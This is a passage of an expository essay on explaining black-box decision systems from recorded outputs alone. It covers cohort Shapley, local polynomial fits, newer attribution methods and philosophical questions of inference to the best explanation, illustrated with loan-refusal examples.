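A feature can also get an attribution of 0 even though the black box depends on it. Mase and colleagues try a black box that computes x1·x2·(1 − x3), which returns 1 for (1, 1, 0) and 0 for everything else. With all eight cases on record, the attributions are −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24. Without (1, 1, 0), every recorded output is 0 and all three attributions are 0, although the black box depends on all three features.

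We can also apply the method to the four loans, where high income and home ownership always went together. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and take row 1 as the target. The average over all four loans is 1/2. Narrowing by either feature first raises it to 1, and narrowing by the other then adds nothing, so each feature gets 1/4. The calculation uses only the record, which is the same under the income rule, the tenure rule and the row rule, so each feature would get 1/4 under all three.

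### Why the method leaves the values alone

Most popular attribution methods change the target's feature values and run the black box again, which gives *interventional attributions*. *Baseline Shapley*, for instance, starts from a reference case and replaces its values with the target's one at a time. Cohort Shapley instead gives *conditional attributions*, which measure how learning one of the target's feature values changes the expected output.

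Someone who has only a record can't run the black box on new inputs. Mase and colleagues would object to many of those inputs even with query access, because mixing the features of two real people can produce an impossible person. Their examples include a person who finished high school before being born, a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, and someone who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. In the seven-case record, going from (1, 1, 1) to the target by changing x3 first produces the impossible input (1, 1, 0). A black box will usually return a number for such an input, but the number may be meaningless because the black box was trained on nothing like it.

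Synthetic cases also make deliberate deception possible. Mase and colleagues cite work from 2020 showing that a program can treat real people unfairly and still appear fair under two leading attribution methods because of its outputs on synthetic cases. An auditor who uses only real cases cannot be deceived this way.

The restriction excludes some combinations that are possible but haven't come up yet, and outputs for those could be informative. Mase and colleagues accept this because they think it is exceedingly difficult to tell from a sample which unseen combinations are possible. They also rely on someone having already removed impossible entries from the record.

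### What it costs

Mase and colleagues acknowledge that defining similarity by hand is a burden. In their study of COMPAS scores, they sorted prior arrests into five groups (0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10 and more than 10) and ages into three. Different groups would give different cohorts and so different attributions. The paper cites older statistical results which suggest that three to ten groups are usually enough for a continuous variable, though those results come from other problems. Its main defence is that anyone can inspect the choice. Some rival methods use a second black box to decide which cases are similar, and Mase and colleagues doubt that people would accept a verdict on fairness without seeing who the comparison was with. This is a good argument for making the grouping open to inspection, but it doesn't show that the grouping is a good one.

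Cohorts also shrink quickly. If each feature halves the cohort, 5,000 cases fall to about one after 12 features. Averages over two or three cases are unreliable, although Mase and colleagues consider them much better than outputs for impossible inputs. The COMPAS study reduces this problem by using five coarse features, which allow 120 combinations, so its 5,278 defendants average about 44 per combination. To measure the remaining uncertainty, Mase and colleagues recompute the attributions 1,000 times, giving every case a new random weight each time. The results vary more for a single defendant than for a group.

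The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features. An exact calculation for d features needs d × 2^(d−1) differences between cohort averages, which is 12 for three features, about half a million for 16, and about 16 billion for 30. The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of feature orders.

### A version for many features

Sampling becomes very inefficient when there are hundreds of features. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) reduce the weight of dissimilar cases instead of dropping them from the cohort.

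Picture a dial z_j for each feature, running from 0 to 1. A case's weight is the product of (1 − z_j) over the features on which it differs from the target. When every dial is at 0, all cases have full weight and the weighted average is the average of the record. When every dial is at 1, only cases similar to the target on every feature still count. Now turn all the dials up together. At a common setting α, a case that differs from the target on three features has weight (1 − α)³. At each setting, work out how fast the weighted average v would change if only dial j moved, and add this up along the way:

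ψ_j = ∫₀¹ (∂v/∂z_j) dα, with every dial at α

This adapts *integrated gradients*, which normally requires the black box's output to vary smoothly. Here only the weights need to vary smoothly, so it also works for yes-or-no features and for black boxes whose outputs jump. The amount of computation is proportional to the product of the number of cases, the number of features, and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. For the seven-case record above, the integral attributes about 0.031 to x3, compared with 0.032 from the exact method.

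Hama and colleagues compared the two versions on particle collisions recorded at CERN. A neural network predicted the combined mass of two electrons from 16 features, such as their energies and momenta, and two values counted as similar if they differed by no more than 10 per cent of the feature's range. Nobody has true attributions to check against, so they scored how well each method ranked the features. They narrowed the cohort one feature at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and plotted its average output. A good ranking makes the average rise early, which leaves a large area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends.

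Across 2,000 collisions, exact cohort Shapley scored 10.2 on this test and the integrated-gradient version scored 9.7. A random order scored −0.5. Ordinary integrated gradients, which needs access to the network, scored 2.3.

Hama and colleagues acknowledge that the last comparison is not quite fair, because the test favors features that move cohort averages, which are the features cohort methods are designed to find. So they ran a second test, in which they changed the feature values themselves and recomputed the network's output. This test comes closer to measuring whether a method finds the features the network depends on, and the two cohort methods did rather badly on it, scoring about 6 against 18.3 for ordinary integrated gradients. The first test is good evidence that the fast version approximates the exact one, but neither test shows that cohort methods find the features the network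 depends on.

The larger trial used 1,024 yes-or-no features that describe fragments of molecules. The output measured how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. An exact calculation is infeasible with this many features, so the comparison method sampled orders of the features at random. In about half a second per molecule, the integrated-gradient version scored 0.32 and sampling scored 0.05. Even with half a million samples, which took 75 seconds, sampling reached only 0.15.

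The dataset's values come from a formula that adds up contributions from a molecule's fragments, not from laboratory measurements. For one molecule picked at random, the value was 1.658 above average, and the 1,024 attributions added up to 1.620. The gap comes from approximating the integral in steps. Some attributions also made chemical sense. For instance, the presence of a nitrogen fragment lowered the value, and nitrogen is known to make molecules more soluble in water. But a program had compressed 45,033 features into 1,024, so each of the 1,024 stands for about 44 fragments, and its attribution could belong to any of them.

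Hama and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the two versions to agree when there are many features. At nearly all settings of the dials, every case except the target has almost no weight, and the calculation then takes a form for which the two methods give the same result. This support is weaker than it may seem, because most of the change in the average happens at the remaining settings, where other cases still have weight. The direct comparison on 16 features is more convincing.

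### Fitting a curve to the nearest cases

Another approach is to estimate how the output changes around the target. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, do this in three steps:

1. Find the m recorded cases nearest to the target.
2. Fit a polynomial of degree k to their outputs.
3. Read off the polynomial's slope at the target for each feature.

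If the fitted score rises by two points for each extra thousand of income near the applicant's 48,000, the attribution for income is that slope, two points per thousand. A missed payment is either present or absent, so the method instead takes the difference between the fitted score with it and without it. Some black boxes have outputs that change in jumps, with a slope of zero almost everywhere. For those, the method compares the fitted outputs a fixed distance above and below the target's value.

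Estimating such differences well requires a neighbourhood with cases of both kinds. Ahn and colleagues therefore sort the record by distance on the continuous features, then pick equal numbers of the nearest cases from each category they want to compare.

LIME can create any number of cases, as close to the target as needed. Most curves are nearly straight over a very short distance, so a straight line is enough. Ahn and colleagues allow a curve because the nearest recorded cases may be farther from the target. A quadratic worked well in most of their trials. A larger neighbourhood provides more data but includes cases that are less relevant. A higher-degree polynomial follows the black box more closely but needs more data.

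A straight-line fit to the seven-case record recovers x1 − 2·x2 exactly and gives x3 a coefficient of zero, whereas cohort Shapley gave x3 a share because it carried information about the other features. Regression estimates what x3 adds when the other features stay fixed, which here is nothing. But regression needs the features to vary separately. On the four loans, putting all the weight on income, all of it on home ownership, or any split between them fits equally well.

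The two methods also measure different things. Cohort Shapley divides up the difference between the target's output and the average output, so an applicant with a typical income may get a share near zero for income even if the program's output depends heavily on it. The slope would still be two points per thousand. If the fit is good, an applicant who wants to know what to change would find the slope more useful.

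The quality of the fit depends on which neighbours happen to be on record. Ahn and colleagues estimate this by *bootstrapping*, which here means drawing a random part of the neighbourhood (say, 90 per cent), refitting the polynomial, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. For each feature, they report the range of the middle 95 per cent of the slopes.

They call this range an "uncertainty interval" rather than a "confidence interval". If we drew many samples and computed a 95 per cent confidence interval from each, about 95 per cent of those intervals should contain the true value. The standard formula achieves this if the fitted model has the right form and the only errors are random noise. But a black box is rarely a quadratic, even locally, so much of the error comes from fitting the wrong kind of curve. Refitting the same kind of curve to slightly different neighbours may not reveal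 that error.

Ahn and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a sine wave. The line fits well over a short stretch. As the neighbourhood grows to include several waves, the line flattens and the interval around its slope gets narrower. In this example the worst fit has the narrowest interval, so a narrow interval is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

They tested the method on a function whose slopes they could calculate:

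sin(a·x1) × cos(b·x2) × tan(1 / (1 + (x1 − x2)²))

Here x1 and x2 lie between −5 and 5, and a and b are categorical variables with values 1, 2 or 3. The record held 2,000 cases. The tests covered polynomials of degree 1 to 4, neighbourhoods of 32 to 256 cases, and subsamples of 30 to 90 per cent. For each combination, 250 points were used to measure the average width of the intervals for x1 and how often those intervals contained the true slope.

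Bootstrapping did no better than the standard regression formula for intervals that contained the true slope less than about 80 per cent of the time. Above that level, widening the bootstrap intervals still made them contain the true slope more often, but widening the standard intervals helped little. BayesLIME, a method that normally queries the model, also could not get much above 80 per cent when restricted to the fixed record, unless its intervals became impractically large. Results were similar for records of 1,000 to 5,000 cases.

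The bootstrap intervals are better than the alternatives, at least for this function. But with a real black box nobody knows the true slopes, so the applicant can't check how often intervals of the width she chooses contain them.

Ahn and colleagues also applied the method to models they had trained on real data. In a model of German credit decisions, loans at other banks and unemployment had large attributions with narrow intervals, while the loan's length and size had wider intervals. In a spam filter with 57 features, words such as "money" and "credit" had large attributions and wide intervals, perhaps because they are also common in ordinary emails about shopping.

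The spam example shows how much data the method needs. It used quadratics on neighbourhoods of 150 emails, but a quadratic that includes every interaction between 57 features has 1,711 coefficients, which 150 cases can't determine without some further constraint. Ahn and colleagues allow for such constraints, for example a penalty on large coefficients, but the attributions then depend partly on the penalty. They consider images and text an open problem. LIME can be used to black out part of a picture and measure how the output changes, whereas a record will hardly ever contain the same picture with and without that part.

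### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Three more recent methods also work from recorded outputs. The simplest, from Li and Ting's *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), scores a feature by how common the target's value is among cases with the same output, minus how common it is among cases with other outputs. If 60 per cent of refused applicants and 10 per cent of approved applicants had missed a payment, a refused applicant's missed payment scores 0.5. For a continuous feature such as income, the method uses smoothed estimates of how common nearby values are.

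This is very fast and doesn't require choosing a neighbourhood. Li and Ting present the use of the whole record as an advantage over older methods such as DLIME, which fits a straight line to a cluster of recorded cases around the target. They tested the methods by masking features with random values, restoring them in order of attribution, and measuring how soon the classifier's confidence recovered. Their method came first or second on nine of ten datasets and averaged 0.77, compared with 0.66 for DLIME and 0.58 for a random order. The test is slightly awkward because it runs the classifier on artificial inputs of the sort that Li and Ting rule out for building explanations. They reply, reasonably, that they use these inputs only to evaluate finished explanations, but someone with only a record couldn't repeat the test.

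Because the method scores each feature separately, it misses features that matter only in combination. For example, in the program that refuses people when exactly one of two warning flags is set, each flag is set for half of the refused applicants and half of the approved ones, so both score zero. Cohort Shapley would give each flag a quarter, because once the cohort has been narrowed by one flag, narrowing it by the other raises the refusal rate from 50 to 100 per cent.

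Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, trained a neural network to produce attributions directly. They generated many artificial datasets, fitted a small model to each, and calculated the model's Shapley values with full access to it. The network learned from these examples to produce attributions from a table of inputs and outputs, so it can also do this for a record from a black box that nobody can query.

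They acknowledge that different models can give identical predictions and still have different Shapley values, so no method can recover the right ones from a record with certainty. Their network instead estimates the attributions that were most typical of similar-looking data in its training. According to the argument that explanations of a black box are inferences, such explanations need an assumption from outside the record. Here, that assumption comes from the collection of artificial datasets used to train the network.

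On 11 real datasets, the correlation between the network's attributions and the Shapley values of a *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees, ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. The network did worse when there were more features, and it predicted the order and direction of the attributions better than their size. A refused applicant couldn't tell whether the network's attributions were accurate for her bank's program. She would also be relying on a second black box to explain the first, which Hama and colleagues try to avoid.

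*Rule of Thumb* (2026) is aimed at people who audit proprietary systems, such as a shop's recommendation engine. A common workaround is to train a model that mimics the system and then explain the mimic. *Rule of Thumb* considers these explanations inherently untrustworthy, because two models can make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms. Its method works from the system's predictions without a mimic, and it can include concepts that were not among the system's inputs. The paper's claim that this "sidesteps this issue entirely" seems too strong. Doing without a mimic removes one source of error, but systems with different mechanisms could still have produced the same predictions.

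## When do similar cases justify the conclusion?

A model-free method will return attributions for almost any record, even one from a program that used none of the features. Suppose the applicant finds six people in the record who resemble her, and the program refused them all. She wants to conclude that it refused all seven because of something they have in common. That is reasonable only if the program treats similar cases alike and whoever picked the six defined similarity without looking at the verdicts. The record also has to include the features that matter, and cases that differ on one candidate feature and agree on the rest.

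### How each condition can fail

Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, assume that similar cases will probably have similar explanations. They argue that if neighbouring cases often had very different explanations, the black box would probably be overfitting, meaning that it follows accidents in its training data, and they only consider black boxes that don't overfit. A bank that has tested its own program can reasonably assume this, but a refused applicant has no test results. Even a good program can have a sharp cut-off. If the debt limit is 20,000, people who owe 19,900 and 20,100 look alike but get different verdicts. The bank may also have replaced the program in June, in which case an applicant refused after that can infer little about her own verdict from those given in March. And two similar people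 may get the same verdict for different reasons, one for a missed payment and the other for suspected fraud.

Similar cases can mislead when the analyst uses the program's outputs to choose them, even if the program is perfectly consistent. Suppose an analyst looks for people who earn about as much as the applicant. He extends an income band up and down from her income, stopping on each side just before the first person the program approved. Everyone in this band was refused, however the program makes its decisions. If it refused 80 per cent of applicants at random, the band would contain eight other people on average, and their refusals would look like strong evidence that income mattered. Cohort Shapley avoids this because Mase and colleagues define similarity on the feature values alone. An analyst could still try several income bands and keep the one with the neatest result, so it is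 safer to fix the bands in advance.

The record must include the features that matter, a condition close to what statisticians call *no confounding*. When cases match on the other recorded features but differ on the candidate feature, they must not also differ systematically in something unrecorded that affects the output. Pedreschi and colleagues mention an image classifier that had to tell wolves from huskies and called an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the background. If a record of its classifications listed only the animals' ears, coats and sizes, an analyst would probably attribute the classifications to their coats.

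*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* describes a method that can sometimes rule out confounding from the record alone. The method tests which features stop being informative about the output once we know certain others, and draws a graph from the results. A plain arrow from a feature to the output means the feature is a cause. A two-headed arrow means the feature and the output only share a hidden cause, and a circle at the tail of an arrow means the data can't rule out a hidden cause.

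For example, suppose that schooling and working hours are unrelated to each other, that both raise income, and that neither helps to predict the verdict once we know a person's income. If family wealth, which nobody recorded, also raised income and the program took it into account, then among people with the same income, those with little schooling would tend to have richer families. Schooling would therefore still help to predict the verdict. Since it doesn't, we can rule out this kind of confounding, provided that the record is large and no two effects cancel out.

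The applicant has one advantage over a doctor studying a disease, because only the program's inputs, and perhaps chance, can affect its output. A bank could therefore help outsiders check for confounding by publishing a list of the inputs, without revealing the formula.

The need for cases that differ on one feature and agree on the rest corresponds to *overlap* in causal inference. For missed payments, overlap means that

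0 < P(missed payment | other features) < 1

for every combination of the other features under study, so that people with and without a missed payment can both turn up. The four loans fail the equivalent test for income, because everyone with a high income owned a home and everyone with a low income rented. More data would help if high-income renters exist and the record happens to lack them. It wouldn't help if the combination were impossible. In an example from Mase and colleagues, one feature records whether somebody has children and another whether their first child is a boy. Nobody is childless and has a first-born son, so no record can show what changing the second feature alone would do for a childless person.

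Mase and colleagues also describe a stricter requirement that some statistical methods for dividing up variation impose. Every combination of features must be at least some fixed fraction as common as it would be if the features were independent. The four loans fail this requirement, because independence would make a quarter of the people high-income renters and there are none. Even two correlated features that both follow bell curves fail it, because some combinations far from the average are too rare to meet any fixed fraction.

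Even if a record satisfies overlap in principle, it can contain too few similar cases, because the number of people who match the target falls quickly as features are added to the comparison.

### Mill's methods

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described several ways to find causes by comparing cases. In his *method of agreement*, which *Empirical Discovery in Linguistics* quotes, we look for cases of the same event that have only one other circumstance in common. That circumstance is the event's cause or effect. In the *method of difference*, we compare a case in which the event happened with one in which it didn't. If they differ in only one other circumstance, that circumstance made the difference.

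*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) illustrates the method of difference with someone in an unfamiliar room who flips one switch at a time to find out which one works the ceiling light. If flipping a switch changes the light, that switch is relevant, and if not, it is irrelevant, at least under certain premises. Both inferences require *homogeneity*, meaning that everything else that might be relevant stays the same. Things already known to be irrelevant, such as the oven switch, may vary.

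Homogeneity requires both overlap and no confounding. Overlap makes it possible to find two cases that match on every recorded feature except one, and no confounding means that they don't also differ in an unrecorded feature that matters. Pietsch regards randomised trials as a statistical version of the method of difference, because the groups are alike on average even though no two people are alike. Missed payments aren't randomly assigned, so the applicant has to look for people who otherwise match.

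The method of agreement is easier to apply to a set of refusals, but it can mislead badly. The program that refuses anyone with a missed payment or with debts above the limit might refuse one renter for a missed payment and another for debts. If the two applicants have only renting in common, we would conclude by the method of agreement that renting led to the refusals, even though the program ignores it.

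The method of difference does better here but, like any test that changes one thing at a time, it can miss a feature that matters in other cases. For example, the program refuses people with large debts whether or not they have missed a payment, so comparing two such people would not show whether missed payments matter for others. Pietsch therefore treats conclusions from this method as relative to the background conditions that stay fixed.

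According to *Mill's canons meet social ranking* (2025), Mill emphasised the method of difference and added a combined method to widen its scope. To use the combined method, the applicant would need to find that the refused people have nothing in common except a missed payment, and that the approved people have nothing in common except the lack of one.

*Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) describes how Ignaz Semmelweis investigated childbed fever, an often fatal disease that many women in his nineteenth-century hospital caught after giving birth. Almost all the cases were in one of the two maternity wards. He ruled out an epidemic in the district because it wouldn't explain the difference between the wards. Medical students went directly from autopsies to examine women in the ward with the fever, but didn't visit the other ward, so Semmelweis inferred that the students were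 infecting the women. After he had them disinfect their hands, cases in the ward fell, which supported his explanation. Without query access, the applicant can compare similar cases, as Semmelweis compared the wards, but she can't change an input and observe the result, as he did with the disinfection.

### Six refusals

We can calculate how strongly similar cases support a conclusion if we say exactly what each hypothesis predicts. Suppose the six people who resemble the applicant are all in her income band. Three of them live in her postcode and three live elsewhere. She considers three hypotheses:

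- The *income rule* refuses everyone in her income band.
- The *postcode rule* refuses everyone in her postcode and approves everyone else.
- The *coin toss* refuses half of all applicants at random.

The income and postcode rules each give the wrong verdict 5 per cent of the time. Knowing about her own refusal, but before looking at the six cases, she assigns the hypotheses probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, called *priors*. Using Bayes' rule, she then multiplies each prior by the probability of the six refusals under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to one.

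| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of six refusals | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 0.45 | 0.95⁶ = 0.735 | 0.3308 | 0.991 |
| Postcode rule | 0.35 | 0.95³ × 0.05³ = 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |
| Coin toss | 0.20 | 0.5⁶ = 0.016 | 0.0031 | 0.009 |

The probability of the income rule rises from 0.45 to about 0.99. Most of this increase comes from the three people from other postcodes, because under the postcode rule all three refusals would have to be errors. If all six people had lived in her postcode, the final probability would have been 0.56 for the income rule and 0.44 for the postcode rule.

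The result also depends on how she states the rival rules. Suppose the program might have a list of bad postcodes, and the other three people come from three different postcodes, each with a 30 per cent chance of being on the list. The postcode rule then ends with a probability of about 0.03 and the income rule with 0.96.

Now suppose we learn that the applicant and all six people drive taxis. An *occupation rule*, which refuses taxi drivers, predicts the refusals as well as the income rule. With priors of 0.30 for income, 0.30 for occupation, 0.25 for postcode and 0.15 for the coin, income and occupation each have a posterior probability of about 0.50.

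Another hundred refused taxi drivers in the same income band wouldn't help decide between the income rule and the occupation rule. Each refusal has a probability of 0.95 under both rules, so the ratio between the rules' probabilities stays where the priors put it. A single refused teacher in that income band would be far more useful. That refusal has a probability of 0.95 under the income rule and 0.05 under the occupation rule, so it would raise the probability of the income rule to about 0.94. If the record contains no such teacher, the applicant probably shouldn't choose between the rules. *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations* (Schupbach, 2023) discusses the objection that standard accounts of inference to the best explanation always pick one winner, although it sometimes seems rational to stay agnostic.

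### The best of a bad lot

All six people were already taxi drivers when the income rule reached 0.99, but the applicant hadn't thought of occupation, and nothing in the calculation showed that a hypothesis was missing. Van Fraassen published this objection to inference to the best explanation in 1989, and called it the "bad lot" objection. We can only choose among the explanations we have thought of, and those may all be bad.

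Van Fraassen's objection is that people who infer the best explanation need some reason to think that the truth is among the candidates. Without one, they are assuming what he calls *privilege*, a tendency to hit on the right hypothesis. He does not claim that the truth probably lies elsewhere. *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which he co-wrote, insists on this point.

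Jonah Schupbach has replied that this is no fault in the inference, because even a valid deduction can lead to a false conclusion if it starts from false premises. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers with a variation on an example of van Fraassen's. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and finds that the cheese has gone. He thinks of three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so the premises are true, but the conclusion is very improbable because he never thought of a mouse. This seems to meet Schupbach's reply, and the loan example has the same structure, since it was true that the income rule beat the postcode rule and the coin toss.

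The applicant could try to complete the list by adding "none of the above". Lipton suggested something similar, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a hypothesis usually makes no definite predictions. Suppose she gives it a prior of 0.10 and shrinks the other three in proportion. She then needs the probability of six refusals given some rule she hasn't thought of. If that probability is zero, the income rule's posterior probability is 0.99, and if it is one, 0.74. She can't determine from the record which value in between is right, but reporting the range is more honest than reporting 0.99 alone.

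Other defenders appeal to background knowledge. Stathis Psillos argued that the theories scientists already accept limit which hypotheses they consider. Ladyman and colleagues object that the better-known arguments for believing those theories themselves rely on inference to the best explanation. Lipton similarly argued that people can rank hypotheses reliably only if their background theories are roughly true, in which case they would also tend to think of true hypotheses. Dellsén replies that "reliably" is ambiguous. People can rank hypotheses correctly by the evidence they have even if that evidence is misleading, as when geologists had good grounds for believing that the continents didn't move.

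The circularity is less of a problem for the applicant than for science as a whole. Much of what she knows about banks comes from application forms, regulations and people who have worked in banks. This knowledge doesn't depend on inferences about this program, and it narrows down which inputs may have contributed to the output.

Dellsén observes in *Explanatory Consolidation* that many philosophers have instead required the best explanation to also be good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has supplied a criterion for this. A criterion might not have helped in the loan example. The income rule gave each refusal a probability of 95 per cent, which is surely good enough by most standards, but the occupation rule was still missing.

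Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows the inference only after people have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so it comes fairly late in an inquiry. This is good practical advice for the applicant. If she had gone through every field on the application form before comparing hypotheses, she would have found occupation there, but she could still have missed an input that appears on no form.

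The best reply for similar cases is to weaken the conclusion. The philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed that if one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, we should infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. We can show similar restraint by reporting only ratios of probabilities. The six refusals are 6,859 times as probable under the income rule as under the postcode rule, and 47 times as probable as under the coin toss. Adding other hypotheses doesn't change these ratios, whereas adding occupation lowered the 0.99 to 0.50.

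Van Fraassen's second argument was from *indifference*. For any theory we choose, there are probably countless others nobody has thought of that explain the evidence equally well. Only one can be true, so ours is very unlikely to be. Ladyman and colleagues concede that van Fraassen never showed that these rivals exist in general, and claim only that they might. For a black box, we can often count the rules that fit the record, so we know that such rivals exist. But it doesn't follow that they are equally probable. If we gave the same probability to every rule that fits, then half of the rules would approve and half would refuse any combination of features not yet on record. We could then learn nothing about a new kind of applicant from any record, however long. To learn from past cases, we have to consider some rules more probable than others.

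### Likely and lovely explanations

The applicant might try to break the tie between income and occupation by asking which would be the better explanation. Lipton distinguishes between the *likeliest* explanation, which is most probably true, and the *loveliest*, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely but not at all lovely. The same is true of a bank's explanation that it refused an applicant because her score was too low.

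Lipton thinks inference to the best explanation should mean inference to the loveliest explanation. Advice to infer the likeliest explanation would be nearly uninformative, because people want to know how to recognise it. He compares this advice to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. He claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. An explanation may be lovely, for example, because it is simple, precise or wide in scope, describes the mechanism, or unifies facts that seemed unrelated.

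By these standards the income rule is perhaps lovelier than the occupation rule, because it suggests a mechanism, which is that people who earn less have less to repay with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lipton later proposed that people who use Bayes' rule should set their priors partly by such considerations. If the applicant does this by raising the prior for income to 0.40 and lowering the prior for occupation to 0.20, the posteriors are about 0.66 for the income rule and 0.33 for the occupation rule. This two-to-one ratio comes entirely from her beliefs about banks, and if those are wrong, the six refusals won't correct them.

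Whether loveliness is a good guide is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. The encyclopedia cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations. It also cites work by Igor Douven in which participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations judged probabilities more accurately. Lipton asks why we should suppose that ours is "the loveliest of all possible worlds". He answers that the success of any other method would be just as mysterious, given Hume's argument that we can't justify induction without circularity.

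Programs that learn from data call for particular caution because they may use anything that helps them predict, whether or not people would find it a satisfying reason. The wolf classifier relied on snow, though ears and coats would have been a more satisfying explanation of its outputs.

Explanations that language models write can have the same fault. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) suggests that these models may be good at producing lovely explanations that are unlikely to be true. In experiments on compiler optimisation and on tuning the settings of machine-learning systems, he compared how often the models' actions worked with how often their explanations were right. When the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations, by 31 percentage points. When they could observe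 more, their explanations succeeded more often, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both settings, so coherence didn't indicate which ones were right.

Critics of Lipton can say that the method of difference is what justifies the inference and that loveliness is just a by-product. He replies that inference to the best explanation covers more cases than its competitors, and that it would explain why the explanations scientists judge most likely tend to be lovely. For similar cases, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, because a refused teacher in the applicant's income band would count against the occupation rule no matter how lovely that rule was.

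### Compared with whom?

People can agree on exactly how a program works and still get different attributions, because they compare the target with different people. Lipton gives the example of Smith, who had untreated syphilis and developed paresis, a form of partial paralysis. Syphilis can explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but not why Smith rather than Doe developed it if Doe also had untreated syphilis. Similarly, the applicant's missed payment may explain why the program refused her and approved her brother, who has never missed one, but not why it refused her and approved her colleague, who has also missed a payment.

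Most attribution methods compare the target with many cases at once. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) emphasises that Shapley values explain an output relative to a chosen set of background cases. In one example, where the background is the whole training set, a feature of a rejected case appears to protect against rejection. The paper proposes comparing the target instead with *counterfactual* cases, altered versions of it that would get a different output. This comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know what to change.

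We can put numbers on this with the measles example from Mase and colleagues, which used these risks of catching the disease:

| | Not immune | Immune |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 0 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Only the 0.03 is a real estimate, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The other figures are assumptions.

Take a person who is exposed and not immune, and so has a risk of 0.90. In one town, 5 per cent of people are exposed and 5 per cent are immune, independently of each other, and the average risk is about 0.04. Learning that the person is exposed raises the expected risk to 0.86, and learning that she isn't immune raises it only a little further, to 0.90. In another town, 95 per cent are exposed and 95 per cent are immune. The average risk there is 0.07, and learning that she is exposed hardly changes it, whereas learning that she isn't immune raises it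 to about 0.86. Cohort Shapley, which averages over both orders of learning, gives these attributions:

| Comparison group | Exposure | Lack of immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% exposed, 5% immune | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 95% exposed, 95% immune | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The person and her risk are the same in both rows.

Something similar would happen with a program that refuses only people who have both a missed payment and large debts. We would attribute an applicant's refusal mostly to her missed payment if nearly all the customers we compared her with had large debts and they rarely missed payments, but mostly to her debts if those customers often missed payments and rarely had large debts.

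Choosing similar cases also means choosing a comparison group. All six people who resembled the applicant were in her income band, so income can't explain any difference between her verdict and theirs, even if the program uses only income. To see the effect of income, she has to compare people in that band with people who earn more.

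## Can a feature contribute if the system never received it?

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past applicants, 50 from the north of a city and 50 from the south. Of these, 40 of the northerners have high incomes, but only 10 of the southerners do. The bank's program approves everyone with a high income and never receives a postcode. It refuses a low-income woman from the south, who asks how much her postcode contributed to the refusal.

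To get interventional attributions, we change the inputs and run the program again. The program would still approve 50 of the 100 applicants if we gave them all her postcode, but none if we gave them all her income. So her income gets −50 points and her postcode gets zero.

Conditional attributions instead measure how much learning each feature changes her expected chance of approval. The program approved 20 per cent of southerners, so learning her postcode first lowers that chance from 50 to 20 per cent, and learning her income then lowers it to zero. If we learn her income first, the chance falls from 50 per cent to zero, and learning her postcode changes nothing. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley's formula does, gives −35 points for income and −15 for the postcode.

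The postcode is an *unused feature*, meaning that the output doesn't depend on it. Interventional attribution always gives such a feature zero, but conditional attribution can give it a nonzero share. Cohort Shapley is conditional, which is why it gave a small share to a feature that the black box ignored. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the disagreement over whether unused features should get credit the "indirect influence" debate.

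*Null importance* (2026) gives a formal version of the interventional position. A feature X has no causal importance for an output Y if

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′))

for all values x and x′, where "do" means that we set the feature rather than observe it. The postcode meets this condition, because the approval rate is 50 per cent whichever postcode we give everyone. But the condition looks only at the overall distribution of outputs, so it can miss dependence in individual cases. In the earlier example with two warning flags, setting one flag for everybody leaves the refusal rate at 50 per cent, although the decisions depend on it.

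### Advice and discrimination

A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs interventional attribution. Moving north wouldn't get the woman a loan, but she might infer from the −15 points for her postcode that it would. Mase and colleagues, whose own method is conditional, agree that moving would be bad advice.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tested this on Lending Club loan data by changing the features of hypothetical applicants in the order that each kind of attribution ranked them. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more. This isn't surprising, since interventional attributions are designed to find the features that change the model's output, but a lower predicted risk is also what an applicant wants.

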